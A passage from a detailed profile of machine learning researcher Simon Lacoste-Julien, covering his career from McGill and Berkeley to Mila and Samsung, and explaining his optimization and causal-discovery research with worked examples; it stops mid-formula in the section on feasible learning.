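# Simon Lacoste-Julien's career, from Berkeley to Mila and Samsung's Montréal laboratory

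## Education, posts and honours

Simon Lacoste-Julien is a machine learning researcher from Montréal. He is a full professor in the computer science and operations research department at Université de Montréal and associate scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post funded by Canada's national AI strategy. Since January 2019 he has directed the Montréal laboratory of the Samsung Advanced Institute of Technology (SAIT), located inside Mila, part-time.

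CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which runs the chairs, says in its profile *Simon Lacoste-Julien* that he is best known for work in three areas of machine learning, the study of how to program a computer to learn from data. The first is structured prediction, which means teaching a program to output an object with linked parts, such as a word-by-word alignment of two sentences, instead of a single label. The second is large-scale optimization, the search for the model parameters that make errors smallest when there is a great deal of data. The third is combining generative methods, which model how the data came about, with discriminative methods, which learn only to get from an input to the right output. The computer science bibliography dblp, in its record *Simon Lacoste-Julien*, lists 71 conference papers and ten journal articles by the end of 2025.

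### McGill and Berkeley

Lacoste-Julien's *Curriculum Vitae* of November 2023 dates his B.Sc. from McGill University in Montréal to May 2003. He took triple honours in mathematics, physics and computer science, with a grade average of 3.96 out of 4. The degree combined two joint programmes, mathematics with physics and mathematics with computer science, both at first-class level, which is probably why he wrote "(basically)" in front of it on his old Paris homepage, *Simon Lacoste-Julien*. He also won the Anne Molson Gold Medal, McGill's medal for the best student in mathematics.

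He was at the University of California, Berkeley, before the end of that year. A class project he wrote there in 2003, an introduction to a structured prediction method, was cited a few times as a tutorial. His supervisor was Michael Jordan, who works across statistics and computer science. Lacoste-Julien wrote most of his early papers with Ben Taskar. Four appeared in 2005 and 2006, on structured prediction and on matching words between a sentence and its translation. Each also had Jordan or the language researcher Dan Klein as a co-author, and one had both. A 2008 paper with Fei Sha and Jordan was on classification. Berkeley's College of Engineering gave him its graduate student prize the same year.

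The Ph.D. is dated December 2009. The thesis, *Discriminative Machine Learning with Structure*, combines discriminative learning, which aims directly at the right output, with structured outputs, whose parts depend on one another. Jordan chaired the committee, which also included the learning theorist Peter Bartlett, the statistician Peter Bickel and Klein.

### Cambridge and Paris

Lacoste-Julien had already been in England for thirteen months when Berkeley awarded his doctorate. From November 2008 to August 2011 he was a research associate in the Machine Learning Group of the University of Cambridge's engineering department, working with Zoubin Ghahramani. From 2009 he also held a Junior Research Fellowship at Wolfson College, a college post for early-career researchers. His main co-authors at Cambridge were Ghahramani and Ferenc Huszár. Their work was mostly Bayesian, meaning that it used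 probabilities to describe unknown quantities and updated them with data. One Cambridge project, on matching entries between large databases of facts, did not appear until 2013.

In September 2011 he joined SIERRA, the machine learning team that Francis Bach leads, on a Research in Paris fellowship from the City of Paris. INRIA, France's national computing research institute, and the École normale supérieure run the team jointly. He stayed on as a research scientist from September 2013 to August 2016. His biography from ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, fairly describes the fellowship as a second postdoc. Mila's French biography calls him a "professeur de recherche" in Paris, but he does not use that title and writes on his homepage that he was a researcher at INRIA.

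In Paris, optimization became central to his work, and his co-authors changed too. Bach was the most regular of them. He worked with Martin Jaggi and Mark Schmidt on a 2013 paper about training structured prediction models, with Aaron Defazio and Bach on SAGA, a 2014 training algorithm, and with Josef Sivic and Ivan Laptev on video. In the same period he received some smaller distinctions, including an honourable mention for a poster at MCMCSki IV, a 2014 meeting, and two reviewing awards from NIPS (now NeurIPS), the second of them for best reviewer in 2015.

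### The return to Montréal

Lacoste-Julien became an assistant professor at Université de Montréal and a core academic member of Mila in August 2016. According to Mila's *Simon Lacoste-Julien*, he returned to his home city because Yoshua Bengio had called for help building up AI research there. Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, had started the laboratory that became Mila at the university in 1993. The university made Lacoste-Julien an associate professor in June 2019.

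At Mila he was secretary and a member of the scientific council from 2017 to 2021, and he has been associate scientific director since January 2021. He joined his department's faculty recruitment committee in 2017 and chaired it from 2018 to 2021, when Montréal's universities were competing with companies for the same people. He was also a faculty fellow at the Montréal start-up Element AI from December 2016 to December 2019. He taught a graduate course on probabilistic graphical models seven times between 2016 and 2023, and a second one, on structured prediction and optimization, six times starting in 2017.

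Mila's scientific director changed twice in 2025. BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director* reports that Bengio moved to an advisory role, Laurent Charlin of HEC Montréal became interim scientific director in May, and Hugo Larochelle, a former student of Bengio's who had led Google Brain's Montréal laboratory, then took the job. Mila still lists Lacoste-Julien as associate scientific director.

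The French version of Mila's *Simon Lacoste-Julien* calls him a "membre cofondateur" of the institute, and his biography on ICML's *Organizers* page calls him a "co-founding member". Mila's English biography leaves the phrase out. The phrase most likely refers to 2017, when Université de Montréal and McGill, with Polytechnique Montréal and HEC Montréal, re-established Mila as a partnership, though neither Mila nor ICML says so. He sat on its scientific council from that year. He cannot have founded the 1993 laboratory, because he was still in Paris until 2016.

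Sources also differ on his rank. Mila's English profile lists him as a full professor in the heading and as an associate professor in the first line of the biography. The French profile has the same discrepancy, with "professeur titulaire" (full professor) in the heading and "professeur agrégé" (associate professor) in the biography. An older copy of the French profile has "agrégé" in both places, so Mila evidently updated the heading but not the text. ICML also lists him as a full professor, while CIFAR still lists him as an associate professor, which must be out of date.

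None of the three gives a date for the promotion. The best clue is *ICML 2025 Call for Papers* (Lacoste-Julien, 2024), an email of 20 December 2024 that he signed as associate professor. The ICML biography that lists him as full professor describes his work for the 2025 conference in the past tense. If his email signature was up to date, he was promoted in 2025 or 2026.

### The CIFAR chair and the Google awards

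The Canadian government created the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs in 2017, as part of its national AI strategy, to recruit leading researchers and keep them in the country. Holders work at Canadian universities and belong to one of three institutes: Mila, Amii in Edmonton or the Vector Institute in Toronto. There were 143 holders in May 2026, according to *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026). Brooks (2025) explains in *Advancing AI research in Canada* that a chair brings five years of dedicated funding. Liam Paull, a holder at Université de Montréal, told Brooks that the money is unrestricted, which lets a group pursue slower, curiosity-driven work.

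Lacoste-Julien's first term as a CIFAR chair was worth $1.22 million and ran from September 2018 to August 2024, a year longer than usual. For comparison, the $24 million announced in May 2026 covered 42 appointments and renewals, an average of about $570,000 each. CIFAR renewed his chair in 2024 but did not state the amount in his profile. A five-year renewal would last until 2029, which explains why his name is missing from the renewals of October 2025 and May 2026.

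He has a separate CIFAR appointment in Learning in Machines & Brains, a research programme on learning in computers and in the brain. He became a fellow in July 2017 and has been an associate fellow since July 2019.

Google funded his research twice before he held the chair. In 2015, while he was still in Paris, it gave him a $120,000 Faculty Research Award. A Focused Research Award of $495,000 followed for the three years from December 2016, covering most of his time as an assistant professor. Both awards funded future research, and he was principal investigator on each.

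### Conferences and journals

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at a few annual conferences, and running peer review for them is a large part of the field's unpaid work. Lacoste-Julien was an area chair, overseeing the reviews of a batch of papers and recommending which to accept, at ICML in most years from 2015 to 2021 and at NeurIPS in four years between 2016 and 2020. He supervised other area chairs as a senior area chair at ICML in 2019 and at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. He also helped to organize two NeurIPS workshops, in 2018 and 2019, on training methods that work like games between several players.

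In 2025 he held the highest of these offices, as one of four program chairs of ICML, with Maryam Fazel, Daniel Hsu and Virginia Smith. Program chairs set the rules of review and make the final decisions on which papers to accept. The conference met in Vancouver from 13 to 19 July. According to the fact sheet from ICML (2025), it accepted 3,260 papers to its main track, 27% of those submitted, so the four chairs were responsible for roughly 12,000 submissions. They oversaw 155 senior area chairs, 1,161 area chairs and 10,943 reviewers. Because of this role, dblp also lists him as co-editor of a 2025 book, the conference's proceedings, PMLR's *Volume 267* (2025). Its eight editors all held offices at that year's meeting.

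Lacoste-Julien is an associate editor of *TPAMI*, a long-standing journal of computer vision and pattern recognition. He has also been an action editor at the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* since 2019 and at its newer sister journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, since 2022, finding reviewers for papers and deciding whether to accept them.

### Collaborators and students in Montréal

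After 2016 his co-authors were increasingly his own students and postdocs. Gauthier Gidel was the most frequent of them in the first years, working with him on generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of neural networks trained against each other, often with Pascal Vincent and Ioannis Mitliagkas. Sharan Vaswani and Nicolas Loizou, both postdocs, worked with him on training algorithms, and Mark Schmidt, a co-author from his Paris years, contributed to several of those papers. Sébastien Lachapelle was his main co-author on learning about causes from data. Since 2022 his most frequent co-authors have been Jose Gallego-Posada and Juan Ramirez, who study how to train neural networks under hard constraints. Bengio has co-authored about one paper a year with him throughout.

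By November 2023 Lacoste-Julien had supervised or co-supervised nine completed doctorates, and eight more were under way. Of the nine graduates, five had gone to companies and four had stayed in universities, three of them as postdocs. Of his six former postdocs, four were assistant professors, at Johns Hopkins, McGill, Simon Fraser and the Higher School of Economics in Russia, and two were at Samsung's Montréal laboratory.

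Gidel stayed closest to Lacoste-Julien. He became his master's student in Paris in April 2016, followed him to Montréal that September and finished in May 2020. *Gauthier Gidel*, a profile by the Montréal research consortium IVADO, confirms that Lacoste-Julien supervised him. Gidel is now an assistant professor in the same department and a core member of Mila, and has his own CIFAR chair, which was renewed in October 2025. LawZero, the AI safety non-profit that Bengio founded, also has a profile of him, *Gauthier Gidel*, on its team page.

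Two of the Paris doctoral students went to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Rémi Leblond, who finished in November 2018, co-wrote the 2022 paper on AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding competitions, according to dblp's *Rémi Leblond*. Jean-Baptiste Alayrac, whom Lacoste-Julien co-supervised until September 2018, was a research scientist there as of the 2023 CV. He may since have moved to Meta, but the only evidence is a directory entry, LLMpeople's *Jean-Baptiste Alayrac*, which relies on a single public source. The entry also places his doctorate at the École des Ponts, whereas Lacoste-Julien lists it at the École normale supérieure.

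Lachapelle started in June 2018 and was still a doctoral student in November 2023, so the CV lists no later position for him. In 2025, he and Ramirez were associate chairs of ICML when their supervisor was program chair.

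## Algorithms and proofs

Optimization methods reduce a model's loss, a number measuring how wrong its outputs are. Most take small steps guided by the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A convergence proof bounds how fast the error shrinks over these steps.

An optimization method converges linearly if its error shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step. If each step removes 10% of the error, 22 steps cut it tenfold and another 22 cut it tenfold again. At the slower 1/k rate, the error after k steps is at most a constant divided by k, so an error ten times smaller can take ten times as many steps. In much of his work on optimization, Lacoste-Julien looks for linearly convergent methods that need little computation per step, or proves that an existing method converges linearly.

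### The extragradient method

Some problems are games in which one player chooses numbers to make a quantity small while an opponent chooses other numbers to make it large. G. M. Korpelevich published the extragradient method for such problems in 1976. Each iteration computes the gradient at the current point and uses it to take a trial step. It then computes the gradient at the trial point and uses that second gradient to take the real step from the original point.

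A small game shows why the extragradient method helps. Let x minimise and y maximise the product xy, so that the solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.5, a plain simultaneous step subtracts half of y from x and adds half of x to y. From (1, 0), this step leads to (1, 0.5), which is 1.12 times as far from the solution. The distance grows from every other starting point too, because the step is always at right angles to the line between the point and the solution. The extragradient method uses (1, 0.5) only as a trial point. The gradient there is 0.5 for x and 1 for y, and applying it to the original point gives (0.75, 0.5), at a distance of 0.90. After ten steps, the distance from the solution is about three times its starting value with the plain method and about a third of it with the extragradient method.

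Smaller steps do not make the plain method converge. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) give the general formulas for this game in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. With step size η, a plain step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 1 + η², which is always more than 1. An extragradient step multiplies it by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 for any η between 0 and 1. If the players move in turn, they circle the solution without reaching it, but their average position converges.

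### Word alignment as a game

Lacoste-Julien first used the method at Berkeley, for structured prediction. In *Structured Prediction via the Extragradient Method* (2005), Taskar, Lacoste-Julien and Jordan aimed to train a program to match the words of an English sentence with those of its French translation. The program scores every possible pair of words using features such as how often the two occur together, how similar their spellings are and where they appear in their sentences. It then picks the set of links with the highest total score, linking each word to at most one other.

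Training should make the correct alignment score higher than every wrong one, by a margin that grows with the number of wrong links. This can be written as a game in which one player sets the feature weights and the opponent picks, for each training sentence, the alignment that falls shortest of the required margin. The opponent may use fractional links, which makes the problem continuous. This loses no accuracy, because for matchings some whole-number solution is always as good as the best fractional one.

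A gradient step can produce an invalid alignment, with a word linked to two partners, so the method then has to find the nearest valid point. Taskar and his co-authors showed that finding this point is a network flow problem, for which fast specialised algorithms already existed. This was their main contribution, and they took the convergence guarantees from earlier mathematicians.

The guarantees also differ between their two papers. The 2005 paper cites linear convergence, provided that flat faces bound the set of allowed weights. In *Structured Prediction, Dual Extragradient and Bregman Projections*, Taskar, Lacoste-Julien and Jordan (2006) switched to the dual extragradient method, a more flexible variant by Yurii Nesterov that guarantees only a 1/k rate. They acknowledge that this is slow compared with standard solvers, but argue that low memory use and steps that need little computation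 make up for it when the answer need not be very precise.

Their experiments are better evidence that the dual extragradient method saves memory than that it improves accuracy. They trained on 100 hand-aligned sentence pairs from the Canadian parliamentary record and tested on 347. The method had an error rate of 5.6%, against 6.1% for the averaged perceptron, a simpler training method. But a commercial solver also reached 5.6%, and plain gradient steps with averaging reached 5.8%. The solver ran out of memory beyond 1,500 training sentences, while the dual extragradient method handled 5,000 in about three hours.

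### From word alignment to GANs

GANs are also games between two networks. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real data. In 2018 most researchers trained both with methods designed for minimising a single loss, and training was often unstable. Gidel and colleagues, with Lacoste-Julien as senior author, argued that the instability came partly from the same circling as in the xy game, and that researchers in optimization had known remedies for decades.

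Lacoste-Julien and his coauthors treated the two players' gradients as a single vector field over all the parameters. Finding a suitable stationary point of such a field is called a variational inequality problem. The framework also covers games in which one player's loss is not simply the other's gain, as in many GANs.

The extragradient method computes two gradients for every update, which doubles the computation. Gidel and his co-authors studied a variant, called extrapolation from the past, that reuses the gradient from the previous trial point. Others had already proposed the same update for online learning. Gidel's group added a proof that it converges linearly when the field is strongly monotone, a condition that extends strong convexity (a guaranteed minimum of curvature) to games. The xy game does not meet this condition, although the ordinary extragradient method still converges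 linearly on it. When gradients are estimated from random batches of data, the group's guarantees require only monotonicity, a weaker condition, plus a bounded convex set of parameters and limited noise.

For the GAN experiments they added the extra step to Adam, a standard training algorithm for neural networks, and called the result ExtraAdam. They trained two kinds of GAN on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The inception score, which uses an image classifier to judge how recognisable and varied the generated pictures are, is better when higher. These are the best scores, averaged over five runs:

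| Training method | Smaller network | ResNet | ResNet, parameters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, simultaneous steps | 6.05 | 7.51 | 7.68 |
| Adam, five discriminator steps per generator step | 5.45 | 7.57 | 8.01 |
| ExtraAdam | 6.38 | 7.90 | 8.47 |
| ExtraAdam with extrapolation from the past | 5.98 | 7.84 | 8.01 |

ExtraAdam came first in every column, and its 8.47 beat the previous best published score of 8.2. But averaging the parameters over training mattered about as much as the extra step. On the larger network, a ResNet, averaging alone raised alternating Adam from 7.57 to 8.01, more than ExtraAdam achieved without averaging. The variant that needs less computation did slightly worse than simultaneous Adam on the smaller network. The experiments are good evidence for combining averaging with the extra step, but weaker evidence for using the extra step alone.

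### Frank-Wolfe methods

Many problems restrict the answer to a set, for instance to probabilities that add up to one. An ordinary gradient step can leave the set, and finding the nearest point inside it may take a lot of computation. In 1956, Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published an algorithm that avoids both problems. It replaces the function being minimized with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the corner of the set where that approximation is lowest, and moves part of the way there. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the algorithm never leaves it.

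*Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Structural SVMs* (Lacoste-Julien, Jaggi and colleagues, 2012; published at ICML in 2013) adapted the algorithm to structured prediction. A structural SVM is trained with the same kind of margin as in the word alignment work. Its training problem can be rewritten with a separate variable for every possible output of every training example. There are usually far too many of these variables to store, but Frank-Wolfe does not need to store them. Its linear problem is to find the output that most violates the margin, which existing search procedures do quickly, and the program only has to keep the resulting model weights.

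The ordinary algorithm runs this search on all n training examples before each update. The block-coordinate version picks one example at random, runs one search and updates only that example's variables. The theorem bounds the number of steps this version needs to reach accuracy ε by a constant times R²/(λε), where R measures the size of the features and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The ordinary version has the same bound, but each of its steps requires n searches. On one of the test sets, with 8,936 sentences, the block-coordinate version therefore needs 8,936 times fewer searches for the same guarantee. The bound assumes a small enough starting error; otherwise, some extra steps are needed. A weaker form of the bound holds when the search is only approximate.

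The dual extragradient method of 2006 compares poorly with the new method because its bound grows with n and it relies on projections, which can be much harder to compute than a search. The new method is also easier to use. A formula gives the best step size, so users don't have to tune it, and the algorithm can compute the duality gap, an upper bound on its remaining error that shows when to stop.

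In most of the experiments, the block-coordinate method with averaging reduced the training objective faster than its competitors. Its advantage on new data was less clear. An averaged version of the older stochastic subgradient method sometimes made slightly fewer test errors, despite having the worst training objective of all the methods. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues called this peculiar but did not explain it. Convergence theorems concern the training objective, and reducing it faster does not necessarily improve predictions.

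### The 2015 proof with Martin Jaggi

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm slows down when the solution lies on the boundary of the set. Each point it reaches is a weighted average of corners it has visited. Suppose the set is a triangle, the solution is in the middle of the bottom edge and the algorithm starts at the top corner. It moves towards the bottom left corner, then the bottom right, then the bottom left again. Each step reduces the weight on the top corner but does not remove it, so the path zigzags towards the edge at a rate of roughly 1/k, where k is the number of steps.

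In 1970, Wolfe proposed a remedy called the away step, which moves directly away from the worst corner in the current average and can remove that corner from the average. His convergence argument had a flaw. Jacques Guélat and Patrice Marcotte repaired the method in 1986, but their linear rate depended on the solution's distance from the edge of its face, which can be arbitrarily small and which nobody knows in advance.

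Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi (2015), in *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants*, removed that dependence. They had published a preliminary version for away steps, *An Affine Invariant Linear Convergence Analysis for Frank-Wolfe Algorithms* (2013), two years earlier. The 2015 paper covers four variants, and shows that every "good" step, one that the boundary does not cut short, multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − ρ, where

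ρ = (μ / 4L) × (δ / M)².

L bounds how quickly the gradient can change, μ is the function's minimum curvature, and M is the diameter of the set. The new quantity, δ, is the pyramidal width, which measures how thin the set is in the directions relevant to the algorithm. It depends only on the shape of the set, not on where the solution lies.

The main version of the theorem requires the function to be smooth (L exists), strongly convex (μ is above zero), and defined on a polytope, a set with flat faces and finitely many corners. On a curved set the pyramidal width can be zero, and then the guarantee no longer holds. If the function is convex but not strongly convex, the general guarantee is only a 1/k rate, though the paper extends the linear rate to some such functions.

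Linear convergence can be slow. A cube in 100 dimensions has a diameter of 10 and a pyramidal width of 0.1. Even for a perfectly conditioned function, with μ equal to L, ρ is therefore only 1/40,000, and the theorem guarantees a tenfold reduction after about 92,000 good steps.

The number of good steps also varies by method. With away steps, at least half are good, because the algorithm cannot remove more corners than it has added. The pairwise variant shifts weight straight from a bad corner to a good one, and its proof guarantees only one good step in about 10.9 million when the set has ten corners. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi call this bound extremely loose, and the experiments are better evidence of the variant's speed. In practice it often beat away steps. Both variants showed linear convergence and were faster than the original algorithm in two experiments, one on recovering a sparse signal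 from noisy measurements and one on finding the same object across the frames of a video.

*Linear Convergence of the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm over Product Polytopes* (2025) continues this line of work. It studies sets built by combining several polytopes and cites both the 2013 preprint and the 2015 paper. The block-coordinate method for structural SVMs works on such a set, with one polytope for each training example.

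### SAGA

The loss in machine learning is usually an average over n training examples, so computing its exact gradient means going through all of them. Stochastic gradient descent uses one random example at a time, which takes far less computation per step, but its steps stay noisy even at the solution. It has to keep shrinking them to converge, and that rules out a linear convergence rate.

Defazio, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2014), in *SAGA*, cancel the noise with a table of old gradients, one for each example. At every step the algorithm picks an example j at random, computes its gradient at the current x and updates

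x ← x − γ × (new gradient of j − stored gradient of j + average of all stored gradients).

It then stores the new gradient for j in the table. Here γ is the step size. On average over the random choice of j, the expression in brackets equals the exact gradient. The expression becomes less noisy as the stored gradients approach their values at the solution.

Two examples with losses (x − 1)²/2 and (x − 3)²/2 have gradients x − 1 and x − 3, and their average loss is lowest at x = 2. The gradients there are +1 and −1, so stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 1/3 would jump from the solution to 1.67 or 2.33. Once SAGA has stored both gradients at x = 2, their average is 0. The corrected gradient is then 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 if it picks the first example and −1 + 1 + 0 = 0 if it picks the second. SAGA therefore stays at the solution without shrinking its steps.

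The proof assumes that every example's loss is convex and smooth, with the same limit L on how quickly its gradient changes. For the linear rate each loss must also be strongly convex, with minimum curvature μ. (A weaker rate holds if only their average is.) With a step size of 1/(3L), the bound on the expected squared distance to the solution shrinks at every step by the factor

1 − min{1/(4n), μ/(3L)}.

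In the example with two losses, L and μ are both 1 and n is 2, so the step size is 1/3 and the bound falls by an eighth per step. The advantage over ordinary gradient descent appears on large data sets. With a million examples and L/μ also equal to a million, a million SAGA steps require about as many gradient computations as one exact gradient, and they cut the bound by about 22%. One step of ordinary gradient descent takes the same work and cuts its standard bound by about one part in a million.

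The step size 1/(3L) does not depend on μ, which users rarely know. If μ is zero, the average of the algorithm's positions is still guaranteed to converge at a 1/k rate. Defazio and colleagues also allow a penalty term with sharp corners, such as one that pushes small parameters to exactly zero.

SAGA improved on several similar methods. SAG, an earlier method that Bach co-developed, uses the same table but divides the correction by n. This makes its steps less noisy but biased, and its proof is much more complicated. According to Defazio's thesis, *New Optimisation Methods for Machine Learning* (2015), SAGA's guaranteed rate is twice as good as SAG's and half as good as that of SDCA, a method that cannot directly handle problems without strong convexity. In tests on four data sets, SAGA was about as fast as SDCA, and Finito did best per pass through the data. The SAGA paper advises choosing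 among these methods by their properties rather than their speed.

The drawback is the memory needed for the table of gradients, which generally holds n × d numbers for n training examples and d parameters. For linear models, such as logistic regression with two classes, each gradient is a multiple of the example's data, so one number per example is enough. For a network with a million parameters and a million training examples, the full table would hold a trillion numbers. SVRG, a rival method, avoids the table by recomputing the average gradient from time to time, but it needs two to three times as many gradient computations.

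### Convex proofs and deep networks

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any point where the gradient of such a function is zero is a global minimum. A strongly convex function also curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, so the size of its gradient bounds the remaining error. The proofs of linear convergence rates for Frank-Wolfe and SAGA rely on this bound.

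Even a network with only two weights violates the assumptions behind SAGA's convergence guarantee. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should output 1 when the input is 1. Its loss, (ab − 1)²/2, is 0 when both weights are 1 or both are −1. Halfway between these points, at a = b = 0, the loss is 1/2, although convexity would require 0. The gradient is also 0 there, so a gradient method that started at that point would never move. The curvature grows without bound as the weights grow, so it has no fixed limit L. Without L, SAGA's step size of 1/(3L) is undefined, and its bound on the distance to the solution no longer applies.

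Large networks have the same problem on a bigger scale. Defazio and colleagues write that no theory was available for SAGA or SVRG on neural networks. Gidel and colleagues note that GANs built from neural networks violate monotonicity, and they give no convergence proof for ExtraAdam. Experiments with ExtraAdam on CIFAR-10 nevertheless show that an idea from convex theory can help in training a deep network.

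## Experiments on how neural networks learn

Convergence proofs rarely cover deep networks, so Lacoste-Julien and his co-authors have mostly used experiments to study how these networks learn. Many of the experiments use small networks or simulated data. Simulated data makes a method easy to check because the researchers know the right answer in advance, but results from these experiments may not carry over to large models or real data.

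### Memorization and simple patterns

A large network can fit its training data by finding patterns or by memorizing each example. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, which have no pattern to find. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) examined whether networks also fit real data by memorizing it. Lacoste-Julien wrote the paper with ten others, including Yoshua Bengio, and is listed last.

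The group defined memorization as whatever networks do when they train on noise, and compared this with training on real data. They used CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. To make the noisy versions, they either replaced the images with random pixels or kept the images and gave them random labels.

In one experiment, they trained 100 networks from different random starting points, each for a single pass through the data, and counted how often the networks misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, many examples were consistently easy or consistently hard. With random pixels, the examples differed in difficulty no more than chance would predict. If the networks were only memorizing, all examples should be about equally hard, so the networks were probably using patterns in the real data.

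Another measure, loss-sensitivity, estimates how much a small change to one training example would alter the loss later in training. Arpit and colleagues summarised its spread with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all examples matter equally and close to 1 if a few matter far more than the rest. The coefficient was higher for real data than for noise, because only some of the real examples had a large effect, while almost all the noise examples did. These networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 units, and were trained on 1,000 shrunken images of digits.

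The critical sample ratio is the share of images for which an alteration too small to see can change the network's answer. A high ratio means many boundaries between classes run close to the data, a sign that the network has learned a complicated rule. The ratio rose during training and was higher for networks trained on noise.

The best evidence that networks learn simple patterns first comes from training sets in which 20% to 80% of the labels were random. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set. It then fell as the network fitted the random labels, while the critical sample ratio rose sharply.

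Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, slowed this memorization. Arpit and colleagues compared it with several other methods, such as adding noise to the images and penalising large weights. Dropout was best at lowering accuracy on random labels without hurting accuracy on real photographs, especially when combined with training on images altered to fool the network.

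The study is now mostly of historical interest. Its networks were small, and researchers no longer treat memorization simply as the opposite of learning. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) concluded that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". According to the literature review in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), memorization does not necessarily cause overfitting, and high accuracy on new data can require it. Researchers also disagree about where in a network memorization happens. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, infers that it happens in the last layers, but the 2025 review also cites evidence that the neurons responsible are scattered across the network. The finding that networks learn general patterns early has held up better, and the 2025 review still includes it.

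### Learning cause and effect from data

Causal discovery means working out from data which variables affect which others. The result is usually a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no cycles, so no variable indirectly causes itself. Three variables allow 25 such graphs, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, too many to check one by one.

In 2018 Xun Zheng and colleagues turned the ban on cycles into an equation, in a method called NOTEARS. Let A be a table of numbers that are zero or positive, where each entry is the strength of the arrow from one variable to another, and let d be the number of variables. The graph has no cycles exactly when

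trace(e^A) − d = 0.

Each diagonal entry of A^k is the total strength of all routes of k arrows from a variable back to itself. The exponential e^A adds up these powers, with less weight on longer routes, and the trace sums the diagonal. Subtracting d removes the value the trace would have without any arrows.

Suppose a graph has two variables, with an arrow of strength a from X to Y and one of strength b from Y to X. The left side of the equation is then ab + (ab)²/12 plus smaller terms, which is zero only if a or b is zero. With a = 1 and b = 0.1 it is about 0.10, and it shrinks smoothly as b does. Training can therefore follow the gradient towards a graph without cycles, with a penalty that grows until the equation holds almost exactly.

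NOTEARS handled only linear relationships. *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues, 2019), with Lacoste-Julien as senior author, extended it to nonlinear ones with a method called GraN-DAG. The method trains a neural network for each variable to predict it from all the others. To measure the strength of an arrow from one variable to another, it multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from the first variable to the prediction of the second, then adds up the products. If the sum is zero, the first variable cannot affect the prediction, so there is no arrow.

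The table gives the number of wrong arrows (missing, extra or reversed), averaged over ten data sets in the simulations. CAM and GSF are older kinds of method that search for the graph step by step.

| Method | 10 variables, about 10 arrows | 50 variables, about 50 arrows | 50 variables, about 200 arrows | Real protein data, 17 arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraN-DAG | 1.7 | 5.1 | 102.6 | 13 |
| CAM | 1.1 | 4.3 | 98.8 | 12 |
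| GSF | 6.5 | 25.6 | 81.8 | 18 |
| NOTEARS | 12.2 | 62.8 | 202.3 | 21 |
| Random graphs | 26.3 | 535.7 | 708.4 | 21 |

GraN-DAG was much better than NOTEARS but no better than CAM. Its results were much weaker on the protein data, 853 measurements of 11 molecules in human cells, than on simulated graphs of similar size. It made 13 errors on the protein data, only four fewer than a graph with no arrows would have. The simulations suited the method because Lachapelle and colleagues generated the simulated data under assumptions that make the true graph recoverable, but nobody knows whether real cells meet those assumptions.

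Without such assumptions, passive observation often cannot settle which way an arrow points. Experiments can, because if X causes Y, forcing X to a new value changes Y, but forcing Y to a new value does not change X. Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, again including Lacoste-Julien, used this difference in DCDI, a method introduced in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (2020). Its score favours graphs in which an intervention, such as a gene knockout that shuts down one gene, changes only the rules that produce the variables it targets.

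Brouillard and colleagues proved that the graph with the best score is correct, up to differences that the available interventions cannot reveal. If each variable has been the sole target of an intervention, only the true graph remains. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a search that finds the best-scoring graph, which training may not find. DCDI also assumes no feedback loops or hidden common causes.

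In simulations with 10 and 20 variables, DCDI did best overall, and its lead was clearest on graphs with about four arrows per variable. The older method GIES, which assumes linear relationships, often did best on linear data. On real protein data, DCDI did only about as well as the other methods. In the running-time tests, it was the only method for nonlinear relationships that could handle a million samples.

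Simulated data can also contain clues to the causal graph. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that in typical simulations the variables further down the causal chain vary more. A simple method that exploits this pattern performed as well as some of the continuous methods, which failed once the researchers rescaled all variables to the same variance. Brouillard and colleagues had already rescaled their data, so DCDI could not exploit the differences in variance. But Reisach and colleagues found that a subtler pattern can remain after rescaling, so DCDI's results on simulated graphs do not prove that it would work on real ones.

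Later researchers have kept developing the approach. *Stable Differentiable Causal Discovery* (2023) treats it as an established family of methods, and *Efficient Differentiable Discovery of Causal Order* (2024) points to large data sets from single-cell experiments, which allow more realistic tests.

### Training with a limit for every example

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do very badly on a few examples if it does well on the rest. Suppose one model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 on three examples, and another has 0.45 on each. The first model has the lower average, 0.4, so ordinary training favours it despite its loss of 1.0. If no example may have a loss above 0.5, only the second model is acceptable.

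In *Feasible Learning* (2025), Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues trained models with such limits. Lacoste-Julien supervised the work jointly with Alejandro Ribeiro of the University of Pennsylvania. Unlike most constrained training methods, theirs has no other objective, so any model that stays within the limit on every training example counts as a solution.

To find one, the algorithm gives each example a weight that starts at zero. Before each update of the model, it changes the weight to

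max{0, weight + step size × (loss − limit)}.

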